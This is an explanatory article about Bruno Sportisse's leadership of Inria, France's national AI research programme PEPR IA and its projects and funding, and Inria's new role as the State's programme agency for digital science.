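# Bruno Sportisse on France's AI research programme and Inria's role as digital programme agency

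## Sportisse, Inria and the steering of French public research

Bruno Sportisse, a French applied mathematician and engineer, has headed Inria, France's national institute for digital science and technology, since June 2018 and was still its chief executive in February 2026. During his tenure the French State has given Inria two tasks that extend well beyond its own laboratories. Together with CNRS, the country's largest research organisation, and CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission, Inria leads PEPR IA, a national research programme on artificial intelligence that began in March 2024. Since January 2024 it has also been the State's programme agency for digital science, proposing and coordinating national programmes in that field on behalf of all French research bodies. Both tasks are part of a longer effort by French governments to set priorities for public research, an effort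 that had mostly achieved little by 2021.

### From data assimilation to the head of Inria

According to Inria, Sportisse spent his whole scientific career with or within the institute. He wrote his doctorate on high-dimensional dynamical systems under Bernard Larrouturou, then Inria's chief executive. In 2003 he and Isabelle Herlin founded CLIME, an Inria team working on data assimilation, the technique of correcting a numerical model with measurements. He ran technology transfer and innovation for the institute from 2008 to 2012.

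In 2012 he moved into government as digital and innovation adviser to Geneviève Fioraso, the minister for higher education and research. In 2013 he became deputy chief of staff to Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy. There he led an innovation plan that included the launch of French Tech, the State's initiative for start-ups. He then spent two years at Thuasne, a mid-sized medical technology company, and in 2016 began the venture that became Skopai, a Grenoble start-up built on AI and language processing. In 2018 four ministers asked him to design a European agency for breakthrough innovation.

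The President of the Republic appointed Sportisse to head Inria by decree on 27 June 2018, according to ERCIM News, the magazine of a European network of computing institutes. The post had been filled on an interim basis since January, when Antoine Petit left to run CNRS. Petit publicly praised the choice of Sportisse, the business news site WebTimeMedias reported.

### Who does what

Two kinds of institution carry out most French public research. Universities and other higher education institutions employ 53% of research staff, counting funded doctoral students. The national research organisations (CNRS, CEA, Inria, Inserm for health, Inrae for agriculture and several more) have their own researchers and run laboratories across the country. The two overlap heavily, with their staff working side by side in some 3,450 research units, many of them joint.

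France's public auditors, the Cour des comptes, partly defend this overlap in *Les agences de programmes* (2025), an inquiry for the National Assembly's finance committee. They argue that having many institutions in one field keeps it lively, and that the rivalry is mostly superficial because the partners pool their resources in the joint units. The drawback for the State is that when it wants an answer to a particular problem, nobody can bring together everyone working on it. Each institution also sets its own strategy. The division of labour is still in dispute. In July 2026, La Lettre's *Inserm, CNRS, Inria* (2026) revealed a confidential Cour des comptes report that recommends redeploying thousands of researchers from the national organisations to universities.

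State funding does little to steer these institutions towards common goals. In 2024 the State paid them €23.9 billion in base grants, which were not tied to research themes and went mostly on salaries and laboratories. ANR, the national research funding agency, has financed projects through competitions since 2005, but it reserves most of its budget for a general call open to any subject. In 2024 that call accounted for 82% of the projects ANR selected and €810.7 million in funding. ANR's calls on priorities chosen by the State funded 40 projects with €21 million. AI had the most projects of any of these priorities, with 17, but received only €10.4 million.

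SGPI, an office under the Prime Minister, steers France 2030, the State's €54 billion investment plan. ANR signs the contracts and pays out the plan's research money on SGPI's behalf.

### Alliances and strategies without money

The research ministry first tried to solve the coordination problem with thematic alliances. Between March 2009 and June 2010, research bodies formed five of them, for health, energy, digital science, the environment and the humanities. The digital one, Allistène, brought together Inria, CNRS, CEA, the Institut Mines-Télécom and the associations of universities and engineering schools. The alliances had no legal personality. Their members were supposed to design joint programmes and help ANR decide what to fund.

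The idea was popular at first because researchers saw a way to win money for shared subjects, but the Cour des comptes reports that the enthusiasm faded quickly. The alliances contributed to ANR's plans for 2011–2013, but an official evaluation in 2012 found that constraints from the ministry had largely settled the choices beforehand. No government ever gave an alliance a national programme to run. The alliances also had no funds of their own, only what their members were willing to lend. The humanities alliance had €220,000 in 2024, including its head's salary. The alliances did leave behind a habit of meeting, and the executive director of CNRS's programme agency told the auditors that, thanks to them, "everyone was ready" for France 2030.

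The national research strategy did no better. A law of July 2013, named after Fioraso, Sportisse's former minister, requires the government to draw one up every five years. The first appeared in December 2015, after two years of consultation, with ten "societal challenges" and 41 lines of work. The government attached no budget to the challenges and no specific funding to the five topics it prioritised, which included big data. The auditors found little sign that research organisations or universities changed their plans in response. The strategy lapsed in 2020, and no government had replaced it at the time of the 2025 inquiry. The same law created a strategic research council under the Prime Minister, but no Prime Minister ever chaired it and it has not met since 2015.

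Some of this was plain neglect, but the alliances and the strategy also share a defect. In both cases, the State asked independent institutions to change course and offered them nothing for doing so.

### The priority research programmes

The State began to change this in 2017, when it created a budget line for directed research, meaning research on subjects it has made a priority. It planned to spend €400 million between 2018 and 2020, but later cut this to €310 million. In January 2021 it launched a successor, the PEPR (*programmes et équipements prioritaires de recherche*, priority research programmes and equipment), with €3 billion over five years, roughly ten times the earlier budget. That €600 million a year still equals only about 2.5% of what the State paid in base grants in 2024.

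There are two types of PEPR. An acceleration PEPR is the research part of a national strategy that the State has already adopted for a technology or sector, and it aims to remove scientific obstacles to that strategy. An exploratory PEPR supports an emerging change that no national strategy covers yet. By the end of March 2025 the State had announced €1.40 billion for 25 acceleration programmes, out of a planned €2 billion, and €1.05 billion for 22 exploratory ones, slightly more than the planned €1 billion. The subjects range from quantum computing to the deep seabed.

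One or more lead institutions, nearly always national research organisations, draw up each PEPR. The committees of France 2030, which SGPI runs, approve it. ANR then signs a contract for each project with the institutions that will do the work, while the lead organisations steer the science and answer to all the other teams in the field. CNRS leads or co-leads 40 of the programmes and set up a special unit to handle the workload. No national strategy was in force from which to pick subjects, so the State and ANR had to write their own eligibility rules in June 2021. These require little more than a national or European priority linked to some technological, economic, social, health or environmental transformation.

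The Cour des comptes calls the PEPR sound in principle but complex to carry out. The larger change for the research organisations was their new role, because from 2021 they chose and supervised work on behalf of the whole field, including other organisations' laboratories.

### Inria and the first AI research strategy

President Macron announced a national AI strategy on 29 March 2018, drawing on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Ministers launched the strategy's research strand on 28 November, as the deputy Philippe Pradal recalled in an Assemblée nationale question titled *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche put public spending on AI over the presidential term at €1.5 billion and declared that France would become the European leader in AI research.

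The government gave Inria coordination of the research strand five months after Sportisse arrived. In an April 2019 presentation, Inria (2019) named Bertrand Braunschweig as director of the mission and added a second goal, a lasting place among the world's top five countries for AI expertise. The plan combined a national programme with recruitment of researchers, more AI projects at ANR, computing power, partnerships with companies and cooperation abroad. A competition for a network of AI institutes, the 3IA, was already under way, and four of the twelve bids had been shortlisted. Inria coordinated only the research strand, while the strategy as a whole had its own national coordinator, Bertrand Pailhès. The Assemblée nationale heard him in that role in September 2019.

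Inria received its formal mission letter only in June 2019, some seven months after the launch. In April 2023 the Cour des comptes published its first evaluation of the strategy and put the investment for 2018–2022 at €555 million, equal to a little over a third of the €1.5 billion announced for AI in general. The evaluation's subtitle, "a strategy to structure and make permanent", suggests that the auditors thought the strategy still lacked a settled structure and lasting funding. In 2025 they also observed that the mission had changed how Inria worked, since it now had to plan for a field as well as for its own laboratories.

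Results are harder to attribute to the coordinator. In a separate audit, *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the Cour des comptes concluded that France's standing in AI research and higher education keeps rising, with several limits. Good coordination could explain that rise, but half a billion euros of spending under almost any coordinator could explain it equally well.

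### What Sportisse said Inria was for

Sportisse set out his views at length before a parliamentary mission on digital sovereignty on 18 March 2021 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition ouverte à la presse, de M. Bruno Sportisse*, 2021). He began by saying that Inria is the only national research organisation in France that works solely on digital science. That is true, though one of CNRS's ten institutes is for computer science. He also praised Inria's basic unit, the project-team, in which fifteen to twenty people follow a roadmap for four years and are then evaluated. Inria had 220 project-teams, 90% of them shared with universities. A committee of Hcéres, the national evaluation body, had also singled out the project-team model for praise after visiting Inria in March 2019.

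Sportisse deliberately relied on Inria's 2019–2023 contract with the State, which two ministers had signed in February 2020. In its preamble, Inria accepts that it is "a tool" of the nation's sovereignty and digital strategic autonomy. Sportisse put it more strongly, calling Inria the State's *bras armé*, or armed wing, for building digital sovereignty through research. He remarked that this was not a trivial position to take in an academic setting.

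The contract gave Inria four duties:

- to concentrate resources on strategic themes, with cybersecurity, trustworthy AI and quantum computing at the head of the list;
- to put its economic effect on French industry first, with a target of 100 software start-up projects a year from 2023;
- to support public policy, including through joint units with ministries;
- to serve the development of the large research universities that host its centres.

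The first of these worried some of Inria's own scientists. In an undated opinion, the Commission d'Évaluation d'Inria, an internal body that helps define the institute's scientific direction, warned against focusing research on a few themes that count as priorities for social and economic reasons, sometimes merely because the media talk about them. Concentration saves time if the important subjects of the next decade are already visible, but otherwise it leaves the institute with fewer people working on those subjects when they appear.

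Sportisse defined digital sovereignty as the ability to control the framework in which digital society develops, along with its values and technical standards. He said this requires enough trained people, starting with schoolchildren who choose science. France also needs to stay involved in critical software, he said, meaning operating systems, open web standards and the toolkits programmers use to build AI. His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that Inria developed. PyTorch and TensorFlow are also free, he pointed out, but Facebook and Google play the key roles in them, and whoever masters the toolkit can steer the people and companies that depend on it. He described trustworthy AI as certified, proved or validated algorithms, together with the whole chain of data processing around them.

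In March 2021, Sportisse told the deputies that nobody builds digital sovereignty "with volleys of calls for projects". With very large sums going into digital technology, he said, political decision-makers had to be able to distinguish opportunistic bids for money from coordinated partners' commitment to a common roadmap. He wanted technological planning because the field's many players were poorly coordinated, but he thought the kind of planning used for a moon rocket or a nuclear bomb would not suit a field in which entrepreneurs and open communities do so much of the work. In 2025, the auditors reached a similar view of calls for projects. Neither argument settles who should choose the partners once there is less open competition. Sportisse did not address that question in 2021. He spoke of Inria as co-leading programmes with CEA and CNRS.

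A month later he answered three questions for the Conseil national du numérique, a government advisory council, in its *Reprendre en main notre destin numérique*. Here he described sovereignty in terms closer to the citizen, as understanding what is going on and having a choice, individually and collectively. He said Inria's duty followed from its status as a national institute "in support of public policies", and he listed among the results a scheme to send a scientist into every class of fifteen-year-olds, software to help regulators monitor online platforms (the Regalia project), and TousAntiCovid, the State's contact-tracing app. He preferred projects like these to denouncing the situation in opinion columns.

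The definition had widened in four weeks to cover nearly anything Inria might do for a ministry. Sportisse had conceded to the deputies that the term was still rather vague. TousAntiCovid also showed how far the idea could go in practice. France kept control of its app, which was based on Franco-German research. But when the mission's rapporteur, Philippe Latombe, asked why neighbouring countries had not followed, Sportisse replied only that sovereign governments had chosen otherwise and that it was not for him to comment.

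He returned to the subject of funding in the autumn of 2021, in an article for the Revue Politique et Parlementaire. He wrote that the boldness of France 2030 lay in accepting that some research would go in the wrong direction, and in not continuing it merely to protect budgets and established positions. He did not say who would decide that research had gone in the wrong direction. He also wanted public research to stop discouraging careers that do not meet the usual academic criteria.

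## How the AI research programme was set up, funded and presented

PEPR IA is the research part of the second phase of the national AI strategy, which the government launched on 8 November 2021. Eight months earlier, Sportisse had told deputies that a common roadmap among coordinated partners was better than many calls for projects. The programme largely followed that approach. The State named the subjects, and three research organisations then assembled the first nine projects themselves instead of holding a competition.

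### From the mission letter to the contracts

The government's mission letter gave CEA, CNRS and Inria two months to design the programme. The fullest account is *PEPR IA*, by LISN, a computer science laboratory that shares a team with Inria. LISN dates the letter to 14 December 2022, but the year must be 2021, because LISN also reports that the three organisations sent their plans to ANR in March 2022, and CNRS's *Plan IA*, a presentation dated 1 February 2022, gives 14 February as the deadline.

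The letter set the themes in advance: frugal, embedded, distributed and trustworthy AI, plus the mathematical foundations of the field. It also called for measures to attract researchers from abroad and to involve French industry. CNRS expected about ten fundamental research projects, funded for four or five years.

Each organisation supplied one director: François Terrier for CEA, Jamal Atif for CNRS and Marc Schoenauer for Inria. They ran what LISN calls an "express" consultation through research networks and the 3IA institutes, and also approached groups whose bids to become a 3IA had failed. They received 252 replies. The directors reduced these to nine topics with advice from a committee of five experts. Each topic had enough teams to sustain a project. A consortium for each topic then wrote a proposal of a few pages.

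Approval took much longer than design. Independent experts endorsed the plans in early summer 2022, and ANR endorsed them that autumn. The consortia submitted full versions in March and April 2023, and ANR, which operates the programme for the State, had contracts in place for all nine by the end of that year. The programme was officially launched in Grenoble on 25 March 2024, more than two years after the letter. ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime. According to LISN, generative AI was "still confidential" when the directors designed the programme and has "literally exploded" since. The nine topics did not change, and the directors left most of the response to this growth to later calls.

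Sportisse had left open in 2021 who should choose the partners. For PEPR IA, three directors and five advisers chose them, of whom at least two, Francis Bach of Inria and Gabriel Peyré of CNRS, worked for the lead organisations. CEA's official launch announcement, *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024), describes the process as open. That is fair for how ideas were collected but less so for how teams were chosen, since the independent experts saw the consortia only after they had formed. LISN also mentions "delicate institutional and geographical balances" among the more than 50 teams, so scientific merit was not the only criterion. But the method spared hundreds of researchers from writing bids that would have failed.

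Two of the three original directors have since left the role. CNRS's *National research programme Artificial intelligence (PEPR IA)* now lists Terrier with Massih-Reza Amini for CNRS and Karteek Alahari for Inria.

### Frugal and embedded AI

Frugal AI needs less energy, computing power or data than current systems. Embedded AI runs inside a device, such as a sensor or a vehicle, where all three are scarce. Four of the nine projects work on frugal and embedded AI, at levels ranging from the algorithm to the chip.

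SHARP's researchers work on the algorithms. They want models that match the best ones with a tiny fraction of the resources, and plan to demonstrate this on compact transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and on small unlabelled datasets. Much of their approach relies on sparsity, which means leaving out most of a network's connections. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs multiplies its input by a matrix of about 1.05 million weights. Setting most of them to zero should reduce computation, but graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently.

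One remedy is to replace the full matrix with a product of ten sparse ones, each with two non-zero entries per row, in a regular pattern called a butterfly. The layer then needs 10 × 2 × 1,024 = 20,480 multiplications, about fifty times fewer. Most matrices fit this pattern only approximately, so the replacement loses some accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 presentation by Abry, Borgnat and colleagues, including SHARP's leader Rémi Gribonval, describes an algorithm whose error with L sparse factors is guaranteed to be at most L times the smallest error that any such product could achieve.

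HOLIGRAIL's researchers work on algorithms and hardware together. They argue that others too often treat the sources of waste in isolation, so they combine number formats that use fewer bits, training methods that take the chip into account, and better compilers. They intend the results for DeepGreen/AIDGE, a national platform for running deep learning on embedded systems. ADAPTING's researchers design modular electronic architectures that can adapt to the task. EMERGENCES (*Near-physics emerging models for embedded AI*), led by Marina Reyboz of CEA and Gilles Sassatelli of CNRS, is the most speculative of the four projects. Its researchers look for ways to compute directly with the physical properties of devices. Some of their models imitate nerve cells and react only when a signal arrives.

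### Trustworthy and distributed AI

The trustworthy AI projects study what guarantees researchers can give about systems that learn their behaviour from data. SAIF's *Safe AI through Formal Methods* starts from techniques that engineers already use on safety-critical software. A formal proof covers every input within stated limits, not just the inputs someone has tested. For an image classifier, researchers might try to prove that pixel changes below a certain size cannot alter the answer.

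This treatment is hard to apply to neural networks because they are very large, hard to interpret and hard to specify. An engineer can define a minimum braking distance mathematically, but not what a pedestrian looks like. SAIF therefore covers specification and design as well as validation, and aims to extend proofs to network types and data, such as time series, that existing tools handle poorly. According to *Verification of neural networks a challenge to overcome*, by the CEA technology institute CEA-List, the institute's researchers contribute languages for writing the required properties into the program itself.

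FOUNDRY works on the theory of reliability, with six teams in Grenoble, Lyon, Paris and Lille. According to CNRS (2024), it aims to develop a new mathematical account of robustness to attacks, corrupted data and changes in the environment, while preserving fairness and privacy. Several teams use game theory, which treats an attacker or a user as a player with their own aims. One of them, FAIRPLAY, is a joint team of Inria, the advertising company Criteo and the engineering school ENSAE.

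REDEEM deals with distributed AI. In ordinary training, one organisation gathers all the data. In federated learning, participants keep their data and send model updates to a central server, and in fully decentralised learning they exchange updates directly with one another. Both methods protect privacy better, though not completely, because an update can still reveal something about the data behind it. They also expose the system to Byzantine attacks, in which participants send false updates. The two defences can conflict, because adding random noise to updates hides personal information but makes false updates harder to spot. *Resilient, Decentralized, and Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* sets out REDEEM's plan to study learning without adversaries first, then with them, and finally the trade-offs between privacy, resilience and performance in working prototypes.

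CAUSALI-T-AI, on causality and learning, bears on trust as well, since a model that has picked up only correlations may fail when conditions change.

The programme has no regulatory powers, but the projects' own descriptions include aims linked to regulation. In its announcement, CEA promised methods for evaluating and qualifying AI systems against regulatory requirements of trust. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament had approved twelve days before the launch, requires high-risk systems to be robust and secure but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Proofs, attack tests and privacy audits could provide some of that detail. REDEEM's researchers expect to contribute to European standards. Their coordinator, Gouy-Pailler (2025), describes the approach in *Federated and decentralized Learning* as "data minimization by design", echoing a principle of European data protection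 law.

### Mathematical foundations

PDE-AI was at first the only project devoted entirely to mathematical foundations. It applies partial differential equations, numerical analysis, optimal control and optimal transport to AI. A deep network transforms its input in many small steps, much as a computer solves a differential equation, so mathematicians can treat training as steering that equation towards a desired result. Optimal transport finds the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It is useful for generative models because they turn random noise into images or text resembling their training data.

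### What €73 million buys

The State allotted PEPR IA €73 million over six years, or about €12 million a year. CNRS's *The 'Artificial Intelligence' acceleration PEPR* gives the period as five years, which would make it €14.6 million a year, but CNRS's current page and CEA's announcement both list six.

In August 2024 CNRS put the nine projects at about €43 million, an average of €4.8 million each. Another €12 million or so was for chairs to attract researchers to France, and a similar amount was for further calls. That leaves roughly €6 million of the programme's budget. LISN mentions two other uses for the budget, scientific events and early help in turning results into products. The projects will hire more than 150 doctoral students, more than half of whom will have supervisors from two teams. The programme is meant to bring separate groups together, and this joint supervision may be its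 most practical way of doing so.

PEPR IA accounts for 2.4% of the €3 billion the State set aside for all PEPRs, but it is larger than the average acceleration PEPR, which has €56 million. It is small compared with other AI spending. The second phase of the national strategy had a planned budget of €2.22 billion, half of it for training, 40% for innovation and economic measures and only 10% for research and technology transfer. The nine AI clusters, university centres for AI research and training, receive €360 million from France 2030, according to info.gouv.fr.

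ANR put nearly €340 million into more than 720 AI projects through its regular plan between 2018 and 2024, according to the agency's *L'IA en France* (2025). That is about €49 million a year, four times what PEPR IA spends annually. Directed AI research has therefore added to a larger set of projects that scientists mostly propose themselves, and PEPR IA can steer the field only slightly.

### Four leaders, four emphases

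CEA's announcement carried statements by the heads of the three lead organisations and of SGPI. Sportisse begins his by calling mastery of AI's development a critical issue of sovereignty, "from the competitiveness of our economy to the proper functioning of our society". This is the broad definition of sovereignty he had reached by April 2021, which covers everything from industry to daily life. It is a very ambitious aim for €12 million a year, which could not pay for a rival to the largest commercial models. The programme can serve sovereignty in a narrower sense, by training people and developing methods that make France less dependent on those models. SHARP's researchers make the same case when they warn of an AI oligopoly.

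Sportisse then says that mastering AI requires "an integrated vision of research, training and innovation". PEPR IA covers research well, but its training consists mainly of doctoral places, and its innovation work mainly of early support for transferring results to companies. Other parts of the national strategy provide most of the money for training and innovation, so the statement is a better description of what Sportisse thinks AI policy should be than of this programme.

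Sportisse's last sentence presents the PEPR as an ecosystem involving many universities, which will "also" produce breakthrough technologies for economic, social and environmental challenges. He is the only one of the four to name universities as institutions. They matter a great deal to Inria, which shares most of its project-teams with them. "Breakthrough technologies" is a stock phrase from the announcement. He does not specify which technologies, and he mentions neither trust nor frugality, although Inria's contract with the State had put trustworthy AI among its first priorities.

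François Jacq, then head of CEA, was more specific, naming trust, frugality and embedded AI. He argued that international competition made it essential to pool and align French efforts, which is closer to Sportisse's 2021 case for coordination than Sportisse's own statement was. Jacq also wanted to preserve France's "strategic autonomy", so Inria was not alone in its concern for sovereignty.

Antoine Petit of CNRS did not use the word "sovereignty". In the English version, CNRS's *Launch of an Artificial Intelligence research programme*, he calls fundamental research "one of the keys to progress at the service of society" and places AI at the intersection of all disciplines. That suits an organisation that covers every science, and is also an argument for patience. CNRS's current page on the programme opens by calling AI a critical element of sovereignty and ties it to industrial competitiveness,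 almost as Sportisse did, so Petit's omission is not good evidence of a dispute.

Bruno Bonnell, the head of SGPI, said that the programme's themes rest on fields in which France can lead, and that the State "gives direction, but trusts" researchers to advance them. His account is broadly right, since the government set the themes while scientists chose the nine topics and wrote the projects. But this trust had limits, because independent experts and ANR examined the plans before the consortia wrote them out in full for a second examination. The State also placed its trust first in three organisations, which then decided whom to bring in.

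Sportisse explained his thinking more fully in June 2023, when Pauline Fréour interviewed him and Didier Samuel, the head of Inserm, for Le Figaro. Their organisations were about to launch a €60 million PEPR on digital health. Sportisse said its central problem was to gather data at different scales, from a cell to a patient to a large group of people, and apply algorithms to it to improve diagnosis, understand diseases and personalise treatment. He also described digital twins, which are computer models of an organ or a patient on which researchers can test an intervention once they have checked the model against reality. He said that the "A" in AI stands for "augmented" in health, because the technology extends the skill of a doctor or researcher.

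When asked about obstacles, he named recruitment and then coherence with the many other digital health initiatives. He thought the government's national strategy and its mandate for Inserm and Inria to lead the programme together were decisive, because they would avoid fragmentation. He added that one measure of success would be "acting collectively all the time". He defended the PEPR method more clearly here than in his statement on AI. When Fréour asked how the programme chose its projects, however, Samuel answered that seventeen projects already existed, mainly on cardiovascular and neurological diseases, and that open calls would come later.

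### Later calls and first results

In PEPR IA too, the programme's leaders chose projects first, and open calls came afterwards. In August 2024 CNRS described plans for a €6 million call on the mathematics of generative AI and a €2 million call that would pair computer scientists with researchers in the humanities and social sciences to work on subjects such as work, law and ethics. A further €4–5 million might go to ideas that had emerged since the programme was designed, including alternatives to the transformer.

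The mathematics call offered each project between €600,000 and €1 million for three to four years, according to Sorbonne Université. By the time ANR published the outcome, the subject had widened to the mathematics of deep learning. ANR's *Appel à projets* (2025), dated December, lists eight projects proposed for funding, four of which have generative AI or generative models in their titles. PRODIGE-AI's *PEPR PRODIGE-IA*, for example, describes a project running from 2026 to 2030 that uses probability and geometry to study how such models work and what can be guaranteed about them. The programme's topics date from early 2022, so its main mathematical work on generative AI began about four years later.

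Universities and engineering schools coordinate six of the eight and CNRS the other two, while neither Inria nor CEA coordinates any. An open call evidently spread the leadership more widely. This fits Sportisse's emphasis on universities better than it fits his distrust of calls.

The programme held its first annual meeting at Paris-Saclay on 18–20 March 2025, where its teams presented initial results. SHARP and REDEEM took part. CNRS had already credited the programme with some early distinctions, including a result in VNN-COMP, an international contest for tools that verify neural networks. CEA's PyRAT came second there in 2024, despite the title of CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition*. The projects' contracts were then less than a year old, so the result probably reflects CEA's earlier work more than PEPR IA. CNRS also listed CaBRNet, open-source software for explaining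 a model's decisions.

Work from 2026 is easier to connect with the programme. In February, REDEEM's *Atelier aux Transnumériques 2026* (2026) brought the project together with teams from the cybersecurity and digital health PEPRs. Speakers presented the DecLearn software for private decentralised learning, tools for auditing how much personal data a model leaks, and a method for removing one person's data from a trained model with a mathematical guarantee. The workshop also showed that the State had spread research on trustworthy AI over three programmes, whose teams needed to find common ground. In April, SAIF held a meeting with talks on faster verified explanations of neural networks and on provable coordination between agents built on language models. The second subject hardly existed when the directors chose the nine topics.

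The second annual days, held in Rennes on 22–24 June 2026, included a review of all nine original projects and a joint session on AI and security with SequoIA, one of the AI clusters.

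## How Inria became the digital programme agency and what the agency does

PEPR IA has three leaders because, when the government commissioned the plans in late 2021, it was still appointing lead organisations separately for each programme. Programme agencies are meant to replace these one-off appointments with a lasting coordinator for each field. Inria's agency covers algorithms, software and uses, while CEA runs a related agency for components, systems and digital infrastructure.

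### From Inria's preparations to the mission letters

Inria was working towards the role well before it had the title. Inria (2023) described support for public policy as an explicit duty since 2014 that had grown since 2020, in slides for a joint meeting with Inrae in July 2023. The slides also listed the programmes it was already running. A programme committee drawn from several ministries had existed since 2021. The Cour des comptes reports that Inria made these preparations at the government's request, so the initiative came at least partly from the State.

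The general plan came from a mission on the organisation of French research, which the research minister gave to Philippe Gillet, a professor and former chief of staff at the ministry, in December 2022. The minister asked him to explore the idea of a programme agency. His fifth proposal, in June 2023, was to give some national research organisations this role on top of their existing work. An agency would organise its research community, monitor scientific developments and coordinate national programmes. Gillet wanted the State to give each agency a clear mandate and each programme a budget, both of which the thematic alliances had lacked. He did not want new bodies, and he left calls for projects to ANR. He also asked for collegial, transparent decisions, because an organisation that plans research for everyone while doing its own can appear to have a conflict of interest.

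On 7 December 2023 President Macron announced seven agencies at six organisations. He went further than Gillet, saying he wanted to "transform our major national research organisations into real programme agencies" within 18 months. According to the auditors, a literal transformation would require the organisations to give up much of their own research and concentrate on planning, coordination and perhaps funding. Their staff and equipment would move elsewhere, probably to the universities. The American system works roughly like this. Eight government agencies handle 93% of federal research and development money and mostly fund university laboratories. France could not have made such a change in 18 months, and Macron did not discuss what it would entail. A month before the announcement, the research minister had told senators that the government would not change the organisations' statutes.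 In 2026 the minister said that the organisations would not become funding agencies.

Inria dates its agency to January 2024, but the ministers' mission letters came only in July. The letters adopted Gillet's version, in which an agency is a new task for an existing organisation. They also made the head of each organisation president of its agency, so Sportisse, as head of Inria, became president of the digital programme agency. Each agency had a trial year to propose research programmes, survey the future of its field and organise its community. SGPI also asked for a coherent innovation policy, although decrees had already given that job to two government departments.

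### Agency and research institute at once

In the editorial of Inria's *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), Sportisse calls digital sovereignty Inria's main mission and argues that it obliges the institute to take on national responsibilities in partnership with the rest of the field. Inria will therefore be both a programme agency and a national research institute, two roles that he says complement and strengthen each other. It pursues scientific excellence and technology transfer in both roles, working in coordination with others as an agency and through its own projects as an institute.

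He does not explain how the two strengthen each other, but they plausibly do so in two ways. Having more than 200 project-teams gives Inria a good idea of which problems are ready for a national effort, and its dealings with ministries as an agency can bring those teams new problems and money. The second benefit is more likely to make other research bodies uneasy.

Sportisse put it more strongly to the auditors. Echoing Macron, he said he stood by the project of "transforming Inria into a programme agency". The auditors remark that this wording does not entirely match reality, because Inria intends neither to reduce its own research nor to give it up. Benoît Laroche de Roussane, Inria's head of administration, reported that its staff grew by more than 30% and its spending by more than 40% between 2018 and 2024. In substance, Sportisse's position is therefore much closer to Gillet's than to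 Macron's.

The State accepted the double role in the COMP 2024–2028, its new contract with Inria, which the institute's board adopted in December 2024. Inria calls the two roles *faire* (doing the work) and *faire faire* (having others do it). The contract's first objective is to build the agency. It also commits the agency to publish short policy papers, roughly one a month from early 2025, and an annual overview. The auditors recommend the contract as a model for the other organisations because it sets out the agency's duties separately and ties them to concrete results.

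Sportisse also drew support from Hcéres' *Rapport d'évaluation d'Inria* (2024), written by an expert committee under Jean Chambaz. By his account, the experts endorsed Inria's strategy since 2018 and how the institute had carried it out, and their ten recommendations formed a basis for the COMP. This endorsement counts in favour of Inria's preparations, but it is little evidence about the agency, which was two months old when the evaluation appeared in March 2024. According to the auditors, the later Hcéres evaluations of Inserm and CEA were the first to take programme agencies into account.

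### A service inside Inria

Legally, the agency is an internal service of Inria. It has no legal personality and cannot receive money itself, so Inria's departments handle its accounts, purchasing and recruitment. Sophie Proust, whom Inria recruited from industry, is its executive director and a member of the institute's senior management. The agency reports to Inria's board on its programmes.

Other organisations separate their agencies more from their own management than Inria does. The director of CNRS's agency takes no part in decisions about CNRS itself, and the director of Inrae's agency attends management meetings only for current news and the agency's own business. The auditors would like every organisation to limit its agency director's attendance similarly, so that the job does not become part of running the host organisation. But they do not want to impose one model, and they accept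 that Inria's follows from several years of preparation.

Inria's statutes do not yet reflect its new role. French regulations give Inserm and Inrae an express duty to coordinate research in their fields, and CNRS has broad powers to run programmes and to have research done by others. Inria's regulations give it no power to coordinate, organise or direct research in digital science. The closest provision is a duty to develop expertise and support for public policy. The auditors find this paradoxical because Inria was the organisation that had prepared longest for the role.

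The gap remained because the government wanted the agencies to start quickly and had promised not to change the statutes. The auditors propose a short general clause in the research code that would let the research minister, together with any other supervising ministers, give agency duties to a national research organisation. Mission letters and COMPs would set out the details. The auditors argue that the clause would make the role more legitimate to other research bodies and give the executive directors' authority to sign documents a firmer legal basis.

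The digital agency employs far more people than the others. Six agencies planned to employ 75.3 full-time equivalents in 2025, 56 of them at the digital agency. This total excludes the space agency, because the auditors could not separate its staff from the rest of its host's. Only 3.3 of the 56 run the digital agency itself, about as many as the other agencies have. The remaining 52.7 steer programmes and partly carry them out, including the AI programme and the PEPRs. Thirty-two of the 56 have fixed-term contracts. An annex to the same audit lists only 29 staff for the agency and does not explain the difference.

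The research ministry pays each of the six agencies a grant of €945,000 a year. Salaries, rent and running costs at Inria's agency come to €5.26 million. The grant covers about 18% of that, and Inria and its partners pay the rest. Another €41.7 million goes to research programmes, for a total 2025 budget of €46.96 million. Inria estimates that the agency accounts for 15–20% of its activity.

### What the agency runs

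Inria (2025) describes the agency's mission as developing a long-term vision for steering national programmes and linking them with European ones. In the annual report, Proust listed nine programmes. Six cover technologies: scientific computing beyond today's largest machines, cybersecurity, networks and cloud, AI evaluation, quantum computing and virtual worlds. The other three apply digital technology to health, the environment and learning. Two further programmes, PIQ and Apollo, serve all these fields. By December 2025, Inria's *La recherche et l’innovation pour la souveraineté numérique* (2025) listed eight programmes supporting France 2030 strategies and two that cut across them.

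The agency's programmes are broader than research grants. A programme can include mapping the field, national projects and work with European or other foreign partners. The quantum programme, for instance, includes a €130.7 million PEPR that Inria leads with CEA and CNRS, as well as work to get new quantum technologies into industry. The programmes are at very different stages.

The AI evaluation programme has the closest connection with government. It is the research and development plan of INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and safety. The general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises steer it together and have a direct interest in the results. The agency's first policy paper, on the cybersecurity of AI, was also linked to INESIA's creation. PEPR IA's work on trustworthy AI could supply methods for this kind of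 evaluation.

The *Programme Inria Quadrant* (PIQ) began in June 2024 and funds scientists with high-risk projects that could lead to a breakthrough. Both university and Inria researchers are eligible. Macron and the minister's instructions to Gillet had both called for more risky research, so the programme has a clear political origin. Through PIQ, the agency gives scientists money for their own projects, which is hard to distinguish from the work of a funding agency.

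Apollo starts from a difficult problem that a public authority wants solved. Public researchers and companies then build software together to solve it. Its pilot project, Catala, turns legislation into reliable computer code that people can check. The team is testing it on income tax with the tax administration, and on social benefits with the national family allowance fund. A tax authority that can verify its own calculations depends less on outside suppliers, so Apollo is probably the most concrete example of what Sportisse means by serving sovereignty through research.

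### From proposal to money

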